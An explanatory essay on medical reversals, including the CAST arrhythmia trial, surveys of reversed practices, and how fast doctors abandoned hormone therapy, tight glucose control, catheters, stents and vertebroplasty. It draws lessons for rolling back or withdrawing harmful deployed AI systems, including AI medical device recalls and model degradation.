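# How entrenched practices get reversed, and what that implies for withdrawing deployed AI

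## What reversal means in medicine and what rollback means for AI

Doctors sometimes adopt a treatment widely and then learn from a better study that it does not work or does harm. Researchers call such a finding a medical reversal. Getting everyone to stop using the treatment can then take years, because clinicians have built habits around it and companies earn money from it. Organizations that depend on an AI system may face a similar problem if the system proves harmful. Medicine has much longer experience with this problem, and one episode from the 1980s contains most of the ideas needed to compare medicine with AI.

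### A treatment that improved the heartbeat and raised deaths

Cardiologists in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats (beats that start too early, in the heart's lower chambers) ran an unusually high risk of sudden death. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. They inferred that the drugs should prevent deaths, as Michael Lauer, a senior official at the US National Institutes of Health, later explained in the agency's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on that reasoning.

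Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, became especially popular. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats were benign. Marketing added to their popularity. According to Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), an editorial by a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist, advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' tendency to cause dangerous rhythms.

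Nobody had checked whether the patients lived longer. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research agency, began with a pilot study of about 500 patients to test whether the drugs could suppress the extra beats. The drugs did so to some extent. With a third drug, moricizine, about 66% of patients reached the target of at least 70% fewer extra beats, compared with about 37% on placebo, according to the trade newsletter The Pink Sheet in *DuPONT’s ETHMOZINE APPROVED FOR TREATING LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS*. The full trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial or CAST, began enrolling in June 1987. Many doctors thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo because they believed the drugs obviously worked. Bolder (2019), in *Identifying Medical Reversals*, repeats an account of cardiologists so sure of flecainide that they refused to let their patients take part.

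The sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes the design. Patients wore a portable heart monitor for at least 18 hours and qualified if they had six or more extra beats an hour, few or no symptoms, and an ejection fraction (the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that is pumped out with each beat) of 0.55 or less. The limit was 0.40 for patients whose heart attack had occurred at least 90 days earlier. Every patient first took a drug openly while doctors looked for a dose that worked. Patients continued only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%. The investigators then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

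The order of these steps made the test unusually direct. Everyone in the comparison had already shown the effect on heart rhythm that doctors were relying on, so if suppressing the beats saved lives, it should have done so here.

The drugs increased deaths instead. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), which is roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. *Preliminary report* (1989) put the relative risk of death at 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

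The trial's safety board, independent of the investigators and manufacturers, reviewed these figures on April 11, 1989. The FDA issued its notice two weeks later, and the New York Times ran the story on its front page the next morning. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. Their doctors knew no more than the patients who were calling them, since the scientific paper did not appear until August. Maloney describes the anger that followed, including an emergency resolution at the Ohio State Medical Association that asked agencies to educate physicians before telling the public. In the agencies' view, alerting doctors first would have taken several months, and patients might have died in the meantime.

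The two drugs stayed on the market. The FDA and the manufacturers narrowed the labels to life-threatening arrhythmias and asked doctors to contact their patients, but left treatment decisions to the doctors. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, found that sales of the drugs' subclass still fell by 75%. At its peak, the subclass made up about a fifth of sales in the wider drug family, so this should have cut the family's total sales by about 15%. They fell by only 12%, even though they had already been falling by 3% to 4% a year. The shortfall is weak evidence that some patients switched to older drugs in the same family, whose effect on survival no trial like CAST had tested.

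The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. The book *Deadly Medicine* compared the toll to that of a war. Anderson and colleagues, writing to rebut it, found no temporary rise in the national coronary death rate as sales rose and fell, and they ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. If all 200,000 users had faced the risk seen in CAST, there would have been about 9,000 extra deaths in ten months, so many users probably differed from the trial's patients. The trial result still holds for people who resembled those patients.

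Moricizine took longer to settle. It was still an experimental drug in 1989, and the early data showed no significant excess of deaths among patients taking it. The investigators therefore continued testing moricizine alone in a second trial, CAST-II, which enrolled higher-risk patients and allowed a higher dose. The FDA approved the drug for life-threatening arrhythmias in June 1990, while that trial was still running. In August 1991 the investigators stopped the trial early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or suffered a cardiac arrest, against 3 in the comparison group. A review by the trial's researchers, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), gives a second reason: the trial had little chance left of showing a long-term benefit. The final long-term count, in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression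 Trial II* (2010), was 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on the drug and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The maker of encainide did not end ordinary sales until September 1991, more than two years after the first results. The Los Angeles Times' *Bristol-Myers to Stop Selling Heart Medicine* (1991) reported that the company still supplied the drug free to patients who were already doing well on it. Flecainide is still in use, with a boxed warning. A later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors have since applied the CAST result to kinds of heart disease the trial never covered. If that is right, doctors can also go too far in abandoning a treatment.

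### Reversal, replacement and de-adoption

*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) uses these drugs as its example of reversal. A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that a treatment already in use is no better, or is worse, than doing less or than what doctors did before. Reviews of the major journals suggest that reversals are common. In a replacement, by contrast, doctors give up a treatment because something better has arrived. The paper gives the example of tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug that replaced an older one, alteplase, in the treatment of heart attacks.

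De-adoption happens when people who had taken up a practice stop using it. Writers on the subject have used at least 43 terms for this, most often "disinvestment". Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in *43 Ways to Leave Your Technology* that it chose "de-adoption" because the word assumes the least about who should act and how, whereas "disinvestment" points to a central budget. Some researchers speak of a medical reversal only once practice has changed. It is more useful to separate the finding against a practice from the end of its use, because the delay between them needs explaining. A safety board reached its finding on encainide in one meeting, but the process of stopping the drug's use continued into 1991.

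Heart rhythm here was a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for what people care about, in this case survival. Researchers use surrogates because trials that rely on them are faster and cheaper and need fewer patients. Some surrogates are sound, as blood pressure often is for stroke, but a bad one falsely reassures doctors and patients. A doctor who prescribed flecainide could watch the extra beats disappear from the monitor but could not tell from any single patient that the risk of death had more than doubled. A benchmark score can also be a surrogate, when buyers take it as a sign that an AI system will be useful at work.

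Reversal is harder to act on than replacement mainly because, according to Bolder, the better alternative after a reversal is often an older treatment or no treatment. When a new drug beats an old one, its maker has a strong financial incentive to send representatives to doctors' offices until the doctors switch. No company earns much by persuading doctors to do nothing. Reversal is also psychologically harder, because the doctor must face a patient who still has the original problem and accept that earlier prescriptions may have done harm.

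CAST was in some ways an easy case. The outcome was death, the trial was randomized, the people who judged the data had no stake in the drugs, and doctors could fall back on beta blockers, which had already improved survival in such patients. The case for stopping was weaker for the bispectral index monitor, which reads brain activity to warn anesthetists that a patient may be waking during surgery. By 2007 about half of US operating rooms had one. Trials in 2008 and 2011 found it no better than tracking the concentration of anesthetic gas in the patient's breath, but hospitals had already bought the machines, which caused no deaths that anyone could count. Bolder cites figures from one large Boston hospital, where about 53% of surgical patients still had the monitor in 2013 and 2014. One hospital is thin evidence, and without an earlier figure from it we can't tell how far use had fallen.

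### Ways to stop an AI system

The closest term for AI is "algorithm abandonment", from *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms by Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024). They define it as a decision by those with authority over a system to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. They contrast it with repair, which tries to fix the system and keep it running. Their definition includes systems that were never launched, but the comparison with medicine concerns only systems already in use, since no one has come to depend on the others.

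The medical distinction between reversal and replacement also applies to AI. A developer that retires a model because a better one is ready is replacing it. Users may complain, but they have a better model to switch to. Reversal is harder. It means withdrawing a system that turns out to be harmful when no better one exists, and going back to an older model or to people doing the work by hand.

Abandonment is the most extreme option. Someone who wants a system stopped can first press for several smaller steps, all of which are called rollback. The authority that can compel each step depends on the country and the law that covers the product, so the last column below lists possibilities rather than settled powers.

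| Step | What changes | Who can do it directly | Who may be able to compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a use | The system keeps running, but not for a certain task, setting or group of people | Developer, deploying organization | Regulator, court, legislature |
| Restore an earlier version | An older model, or the procedure that came before the system, takes over | Developer for a model it hosts; deploying organization if it has kept the older model or procedure | Regulator or court, more often by forbidding the new version than by choosing the fallback |
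| Cut off access | Users' requests no longer reach the model | Developer or cloud provider; an employer, for its own staff | Regulator, court |
| Withdraw or recall the product | The supplier stops supplying it and, in a recall, also tries to retrieve or disable copies already supplied | Developer or vendor | Regulator, court |
| Delete the model | A holder destroys the trained parameters | Anyone who holds a copy, for that copy | Regulator or court, against holders it can find and reach |

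The FDA restricted the use of encainide and flecainide by changing their labels. In 1991, Bristol-Myers Squibb decided to withdraw encainide but made an exception for existing users, and an AI supplier could do the same for customers who cannot move quickly. Restoring an earlier version of an AI system helps only if that version lacks the fault.

The table doesn't include the people a system harms. They can complain, sue or go to the press, but someone else decides whether to withdraw it. In most of the abandoned cases that Johnson and colleagues examined, the organization that built or used the algorithm chose to stop. Twitter, for example, gave up an algorithm that cropped users' images, and the Korean start-up ScatterLab disabled its chatbot. Where owners would not cooperate, outsiders sometimes made the decision. A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using a system that falsely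 flagged residents for benefits fraud, and the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Cases that went through courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. Every policy the study found that banned algorithms outright prohibited their use but not their development.

Medicine's experience is useful here only if the same factors govern stopping in both fields: how strong the evidence of harm had to be before anyone acted, what kept the practice going after that, and which measures got people to quit. There is reason to expect some overlap, because in both fields hospitals, companies and public agencies come to depend on what would be withdrawn. But two differences are clear from the outset, and they have opposite effects.

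The first concerns hosted models, which run on the servers of a developer or cloud provider. In April 1989 the FDA could not remove the pills from 200,000 medicine cabinets. It had to notify doctors and pharmacies, and the doctors had to find their patients. A developer can change or switch off a hosted model for every user within hours, without persuading any of them. That removes the slowest part of withdrawing a drug, but the developer still has to decide to act. Johnson and colleagues found algorithms whose owners dropped them within hours of discovering harm, and others that went on doing harm for years. Switching off a hosted model also affects every user at once, including those for whom it was working well and who have no substitute ready. The patients who continued to receive encainide free of charge in 1991 were in a similar position.

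The second difference concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall copies that people already have. It can stop offering the download and warn people, which is close to what the FDA and the manufacturers did, but it has less control over whether people keep using the model. A downloaded model can be used indefinitely, whereas a patient who has finished a bottle of flecainide needs a new prescription, and each renewal gives a doctor or pharmacist another chance to stop the drug.

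## Reviews that count how often established practices fail when tested

CAST tested only one family of drugs. Several teams of researchers have gone through years of leading medical journals to count how often established practices fail a proper test.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010, of which 1,344 assessed a medical practice. A new practice beat the standard of care in 756 of these (classed as "replacement") and did not in 165 ("back to the drawing board"). An established practice beat a lesser standard in 138 ("reaffirmation") and did no better than one in 146 ("reversal"). The other 139 were inconclusive.

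Most of these articles concerned new treatments. Only 363 tested an established practice. Of those, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers, extended the search to JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal from 2011 to 2017. The team considered only randomized trials, 3,017 of which tested a medical practice. They counted a practice as established if guidelines endorsed it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even occasionally. They relied on the trial authors' own view of whether a result was negative. This produced 415 candidate reversals. The team then looked for systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, and dropped 19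 candidates because a review contradicted the negative trial. Systematic reviews agreed with 209 of the remaining 396 reversals, but for the other 187 the reviews were inconclusive or nobody had done one.

In *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021) applied much the same method to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. They counted a trial as negative if it missed statistical significance on its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure. Three practicing oncologists checked each case. They found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices.

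In *Evidence Reversal*, a master's thesis at Western University in Canada, Qureshi (2017) reviewed a longer period of the New England Journal and found the highest share, 54%.

| Journals and years | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share of those tests | Share of all tests, new practices included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% | 11% |
| JAMA and Lancet, 2003–2017; New England Journal, 2011–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% | 13% |
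| Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% | 4% |
| New England Journal, 2000–2016 | 611 | about 330 | 54% | not counted |

Much of the spread in reversal rates probably comes from how the teams sorted the trials. Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed 54% of their trials as tests of established practices, whereas Prasad and colleagues classed only 27% of their articles that way. A looser definition of "established" adds more trials to the denominator, which lowers the reversal rate. Reversals make up a similar share of all tests in the two reviews. The reviews also differ in how they treat inconclusive trials. Qureshi's analysis leaves them out and compares reversals only with reaffirmations. Doing the same for Prasad's 2013 review raises its rate from 40% to 51%, which is near Qureshi's figure.

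### From tested practices to all practices

The 40% figure attracted a lot of attention. Bryson (2014) recalls in *Back to the future*, an editorial in an anesthesia journal, that a commentary published with the review said there were "major questions" about a sizeable portion of everyday care. The New York Times told readers that medical procedures might be useless or worse.

The 40% figure covers only practices that somebody chose to test, and people rarely pay for a large trial of something that nobody doubts. It therefore does not mean that 40% of all medical practice is useless. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, recommend deliberately testing the practices with the weakest evidence first.

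An invented example shows how far the failure rate among tested practices can exceed the rate among all practices. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices. Experts doubt 200 of them, and 55% of those would fail a trial. Experts trust the other 800, and 5% of those would fail. In all, 150 of the 1,000 practices would fail, or 15%. Suppose researchers test half of the doubted practices and one in twenty of the trusted ones. They run 140 trials, and 57 of the practices fail, or 41%.

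Prasad and Ioannidis cite an analysis of systematic reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of treatments. Nobody knows whether these untested practices would fail as often as the 40% rate found among tested ones, so we can't multiply the two figures and conclude that about a fifth of medicine will turn out to be wrong.

Most of the articles used to calculate the 11% in the last column tested new treatments, so that figure isn't the failure rate of medicine either. Haslam and colleagues make a similar mistake when they take their 4% as a sign that most cancer practices in use have good evidence behind them, because two-thirds of the trials used to calculate it tested new practices.

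Selection can also hide failures, because doctors may be so sure of a practice that they consider a trial unethical, as many did before CAST. The true share of bad practices is therefore unknown, though probably well below 40%.

A practice can also be counted as reversed without proof that it causes harm or lacks benefit. The 2019 list includes yearly mammograms for women in their forties because of a trial in which breast cancer deaths were 17% lower with screening, a result that was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase). Another entry, the sleeping pill zopiclone for older adults, rests on a trial that gave the drug to 16 people and a placebo to 12. Stopping a practice on evidence like this may still be reasonable, since the practice has drawbacks and the burden of proof should fall on those who want to continue it. But this evidence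 is weaker than the evidence from CAST.

### What the failed practices had in common

Drugs made up a third of the 396 reversals and procedures a fifth. Vitamins, supplements and foods came next, at 13%. Heart disease was the largest medical category, at 20%, although that may partly reflect how many trials cardiologists run. *The reversal of cardiology practices*, which draws on the 2013 list, groups the heart examples under headings such as rhythm drugs, cholesterol treatment and stents.

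Some of the practices that failed were monitoring tools. The pulmonary artery catheter, a tube that doctors thread into the artery leading to the lungs to measure pressures there, appears in both lists. Hospitals across the United States adopted it after its introduction in the 1970s. In a trial of 413 patients with heart failure, the catheter made no difference to survival, and 21.9% of those who had one suffered adverse events, compared with 11.5% of those who did not.

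Prasad and colleagues, quoted by Bryson, found that many reversed practices had rested on weak evidence, vocal support from prominent advocates, and faith that the mechanism was sound. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of medical evidence, similarly told Ipaktchian (2012) that many such practices began long ago with little or no evidence. Compression stockings for stroke patients are a typical example. National guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots, though few trials had studied people who had just had a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 such patients, clots were as common with the stockings as without them, and adverse events were more common with them.

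Randomized trials did exist for Bryson's own example, the use of beta blockers around the time of surgery. Two small trials, with 27 deaths between them, reported very large benefits, and by 2001 a US government agency had endorsed the practice as a marker of patient safety. Three larger and better trials then failed to show a benefit, but clinicians largely ignored them. Opinion changed only after an international trial of unprecedented size was published in 2008. The 2013 list omits this reversal because the trial appeared in a different journal, so the lists are incomplete even for well-known cases.

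Such practices can last a long time before anyone tests them properly. Haslam and colleagues found that cancer doctors had used the reversed practices for a median of nine years, with a range of 1 to 50 years, before the contrary trials were published. These figures are minimums because the team could date a practice only from published evidence of its use.

Companies helped fund only a minority of the tests. Industry alone funded 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, and 64% had no industry money. In the cancer journals, industry helped fund 41% of the reversal trials, compared with 78% of cancer trials generally over a similar period. A company has little to gain from a trial that might show that a product it already sells doesn't work.

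### Counting failures in AI

No equivalent count exists for AI. It would involve taking systems already in use, comparing each with something simpler, such as an older version or staff working without it, and recording how many did no better. Even in medicine, where the FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, there are very few tests to count. A 2026 paper is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a trial in patients. Researchers have tested a few products after release, including a widely used model that predicts sepsis, but a few tests of systems that already looked doubtful would repeat the selection problem on a smaller scale.

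In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted recalls instead, matching 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. More than half of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

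Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recalls, and some devices had several. Only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning neither a prospective trial nor a test on existing patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

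A newer analysis makes the link between validation and recalls look less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 (4.8%) were recalled, after a median of 458 days. In the raw figures, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other features, devices for which this information was missing had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no difference. Physical form mattered more, with companies recalling 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Some of these recalls may therefore have had little to do with AI.

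Recalls are a poor substitute for reversals. A company recalls a device because it malfunctions or breaks a rule, and a software fix may be enough to keep it in use. A device that works as designed but helps nobody gives no reason for a recall, so the pulmonary artery catheter could have passed this kind of check for decades.

Unlike most treatments, AI systems can also fail by getting worse with age. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard types of model, from a simple regression to a neural network, with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs. In each deployment, they trained the model on a year of data, let a random amount of time pass, and divided its error on new data by its error at the start. They kept only pairs in which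 the model predicted well at first, and avoided datasets with abrupt changes.

Performance degraded over time in 91% of the pairs. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed suddenly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but individual predictions became erratic, which would be harder for users to notice. Two models trained on the same data could age quite differently.

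The 91% comes from simulations with small prediction models that nobody retrained, and it includes mild declines as well as severe ones, so it doesn't measure the share of deployed AI systems that go bad. It does suggest that a good test result for an AI system stays valid for less time than a good result from a drug trial. Buyers would have to keep testing such a system to know whether it still works, and a system that was worth adopting could later deserve withdrawal even if nobody had changed it.

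Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from the press, users or manufacturers, can't supply the missing rate because nobody knows how many AI systems are in use or how often people use them. A hundred reported failures would mean a 10% failure rate among 1,000 systems but 0.1% among 100,000. If reports double in a year, the systems may have become worse, there may be twice as many of them, or journalists may have become more interested. The reports also miss some harms, because people often don't notice that an algorithm has harmed them. Counts of AI projects that governments have cancelled can't supply a rate either, since few governments publish a full list of the systems they run.

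Medical devices are the best case because the FDA's list shows how many products it has authorized, though not how many hospitals use each one. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse-event database and safety notices from 18 European countries and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices. Those devices may be safe, they may be rarely used, or their users may not report problems.

The developer or cloud provider of a hosted model can count every request, so either could publish usage figures as a denominator for the harms it learns of. Nobody has such a count for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

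## Records of medical use before and after contrary evidence

Counts of reversals show how often established practices fail, but not how doctors respond. Researchers study the response using records that pharmacies, hospitals and insurers already keep, such as prescriptions, discharge records and bills. With enough years of data, they can see whether use of a practice changed after a trial produced evidence against it.

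Five practices have records good enough to compare: hormone therapy for menopause, tight control of blood sugar in intensive care, the pulmonary artery catheter, stents for stable chest pain, and vertebroplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into a fractured bone of the spine. After contrary evidence was published, prescriptions for the leading hormone combination fell by two-thirds within a year, while tight control of blood sugar did not decline in nearly four years.

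### How an interrupted time series works

A simple before-and-after comparison misleads if use was already rising or falling. An interrupted time series deals with this by fitting a line to the data from before the event and extending it past the event. The extended line estimates what would have happened otherwise, and the gap between that line and actual use is the estimated effect. The usual equation is:

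use = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the event

Here a is the level of use at the start and b is the trend before the event. "After" equals 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so c is the immediate change in level. "Time since the event" is 0 until the event, so d is the change in trend. c is negative if many doctors stop at once, and d is negative if they give the practice up gradually.

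Suppose surgeons perform an operation 100 times in the quarter before a trial appears, and the number has been growing by 2 a quarter. Two years later they perform it 90 times in a quarter. That is 10 fewer than before the trial, but the old trend would have brought the number to 116, so the real fall is 26. If the number had instead been shrinking by 2 a quarter, the old trend would have brought it to 84, and 90 would mean the decline had slowed.

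The method can't separate the effects of events that happen together. A major trial brings press coverage, insurers may change what they pay for, and companies may stop advertising. Niven and colleagues' review of de-adoption lists a study that found a substantial drop in spending on the promotion of hormone therapy after the 2002 trial. A reader who only wants to know whether a trial ended a practice can count these changes as part of its effect, but the graph doesn't show which of them to use next time. A comparison series, such as one for a similar procedure that the trial did not concern, helps rule out unrelated causes like a recession, but many studies lack one.

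The earlier trend can also change shortly before the event. The FDA announced in November 2025 that it would remove prominent warnings from menopause hormones. At Johns Hopkins, prescribing stayed between 18 and 28 orders per 1,000 patients until the end of 2024, rose from 35 to 50 during 2025, and reached 61 in the first quarter of 2026 (Sarnak, 2026, *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy*). Much of the rise came before the announcement, so comparing only 2024 with 2026 would wrongly credit the announcement with at least doubling prescriptions.

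### What happened to the five practices

Before 2002, doctors prescribed hormones to treat hot flashes and in the hope of preventing heart disease, bone loss and cognitive decline. *Overview of Aging, Skin Health, Estrogen, Menopause and HRT* recounts that many women without troublesome symptoms took them for years. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US trial that began in 1993, tested this preventive use. In 2002, its investigators stopped the part of the trial that tested estrogen combined with a progestin, after an average of 5.2 years. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the combination increased heart disease, strokes and blood clots but had no effect on overall deaths. Breast cancer also rose by about eight cases a year for every 10,000 women.

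Prescriptions fell quickly after the trial. Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004), in *National Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, followed US prescriptions from 1995 to mid-2003. Annual prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million by 1999, then held steady. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the combination used in the trial, were 66% lower than a year earlier. Hormone therapy prescriptions were on course to total 57 million in 2003, about the same as in 1995. Use had still not recovered two decades later. Gotkine and Sohrabi (2026), in *2007 to 2023 Saw Decline in Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use*, report a further decline among women aged 40 and older.

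An earlier trial of the same combination, the 1998 Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study, had much less effect on use. It found that the combination did not prevent heart attacks in women who already had heart disease. Haas and colleagues (2004) found that hormone use among women who came for mammograms in San Francisco fell by about 1% a quarter after the 1998 trial and by 18% a quarter after the 2002 trial.

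In 2001 researchers in Leuven, Belgium, reported that surgical patients in intensive care were less likely to die if staff gave them enough insulin to keep their blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL, a practice known as tight control. Critical care organizations pushed hard for early adoption, according to NEJM Journal Watch, although the Leuven team could not repeat the result in its own medical patients. According to a Society of Hospital Medicine blog post, quality programs added the practice to their "bundles", the sets of steps that hospitals follow together. In March 2009, NICE-SUGAR, a trial of about 6,100 patients, found that tight control caused roughly one extra death for every 38 patients treated.

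Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, used an interrupted time series to study 353,464 patients in 113 US intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range. That share then grew by a relative 1.7% each quarter, a pace that would have brought it to about 28% by early 2009. After NICE-SUGAR, the share did not change significantly. Bejaimal, in *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence-based literature*, reported that it was 27.5% at the end of 2012.

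Bejaimal notes a weakness in this measure, since the database recorded blood sugar readings but not insulin doses, and some patients fall within the range on their own. The 17.2% had done so before the Leuven trial gave anyone a reason to aim for it, so the practice probably explains only the ten percentage points added later. Dangerously low readings dropped by 22.4% right after NICE-SUGAR, which suggests that some units became more careful. But if most units had returned to a looser target, the share in the tight range should have moved back toward 17%, and it did not.

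Australia and New Zealand had less use of intensive insulin to reverse. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* examined 49 units there and found that none had used it before or after NICE-SUGAR.

Use of the pulmonary artery catheter began to fall before any large randomized trial reported. In the mid-1980s, up to 40% of critically ill patients had one, according to *The uses of right heart catheterization in cardio-pulmonary disease*. In 1996, an observational study comparing patients with and without a catheter suggested that it increased deaths. *Trends in the use of the pulmonary artery catheter* (Wiener and Welch, 2007) reports that, in a national sample of US hospital admissions, catheter use fell 65% between 1993 and 2004, from 5.66 to 1.99 per 1,000 medical admissions. The trend changed significantly after the 1996 study. The fall was just as steep among patients who died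 in hospital, so a change in severity of illness probably doesn't explain it.

Doctors also had alternatives. Marik (2013), in *Obituary*, describes how bedside ultrasound and other less invasive monitors arrived at about the time the catheter's reputation fell, so doctors were partly replacing it. Use fell unevenly. Wiener and Welch found a drop of 81% in heart attack patients and 54% in patients with severe infection. In heart failure, use fell from 9.1 per 1,000 admissions in 1999 to 4.0 in 2009, then rose to 5.8 by 2013, according to *A Drop of Danger*. Heart surgeons never gave up the catheter. *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery* calls their field an outlier, both for its widespread use of the catheter and for its lack of good trials.

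Stents are small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open. They save lives in emergencies such as heart attacks, and for years cardiologists assumed they would also protect people with stable chest pain. The COURAGE trial (2007) randomly assigned 2,287 such patients to drugs alone or drugs plus a stent procedure and found no difference in deaths or heart attacks. ISCHEMIA, a trial of 5,179 patients published in 2020, reached a similar result. Stents can still relieve chest pain, so some procedures for stable patients remain appropriate.

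Several studies in the review by Niven and colleagues found fewer procedures after COURAGE, and one found that the drop lasted at least two years. Another found that a considerable number of stable patients still received stents. Using a national registry, Desai and colleagues (2015) found that non-emergency procedures fell 34%, from 89,704 in 2010 to 59,375 in 2014. Emergency procedures hardly changed, which makes a general shift away from stents unlikely. But the decline may not be due to COURAGE alone, because the count begins three years after it and professional societies had meanwhile published criteria for appropriate use. The share of non-emergency patients whose records listed severe chest pain also more than doubled. Doctors may have chosen patients better or described similar patients as sicker.

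The effect of ISCHEMIA is harder still to measure. The trial reported its results in November 2019 and published them the next spring, just as hospitals were cancelling non-emergency procedures because of COVID-19. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot cleanly separate the trial's effect from the pandemic's.

Combined use of vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty, a variant in which the doctor first inflates a balloon inside the bone, grew by 741% in the United States from 2001 to 2008, according to *Unwarranted regional variation in vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty in Switzerland*. In August 2009 two trials compared vertebroplasty with a sham procedure and found no difference in pain or disability. A year later the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons recommended against vertebroplasty but left kyphoplasty as an option with limited evidence.

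In Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, doctors performed 15,742 vertebroplasties in 2009 and 8,419 in 2014, a fall of 47% (Ong, Beall and colleagues, 2017, *Were VCF patients at higher risk of mortality*). Kyphoplasty, which the sham trials had not tested, fell by only 12% from its 2008 peak. Changes in insurance coverage, which Ong and colleagues mention as a rival explanation, may have caused some of the decline.

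Smieliauskas, Lam and Howard, whose study Science-Based Medicine describes in detail, ran an interrupted time series analysis of every vertebroplasty in Florida's hospitals and surgery centers from 2005 to 2012. Use of the procedure fell by 51.5% overall, mainly through a change in trend. It did not change significantly among interventional radiologists, who invented the procedure and performed 57% of the total, but it fell by 73.1% among doctors in other specialties.

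### Which features go with faster stopping

| Practice | Finding | Who decides | Who earns from it | Alternative | Part of protocols | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone therapy | Harm | Doctor and patient; the patient can stop alone | Mainly the maker | Few as effective for hot flashes; none needed by women without symptoms | No | Down 66% in a year (Prempro) |
| Tight blood sugar control | Harm | The intensive care unit | Nobody much; it takes nurses' time | A looser target | Yes | None in nearly four years |
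| Pulmonary artery catheter | Suspected harm, then no benefit | Doctor at the bedside | Doctor and maker | Ultrasound, less invasive monitors | Not usually | Down 65% in 11 years |
| Stents for stable chest pain | No fewer deaths or heart attacks | Cardiologist, with the patient's consent | Cardiologist, hospital and maker | Drugs | Not usually | Down 34% in four years |
| Vertebroplasty | No better than a sham | Radiologist or surgeon, with the patient's consent | Radiologist or surgeon, hospital and maker | Painkillers, braces, kyphoplasty | Not usually | Down 47% in five years |

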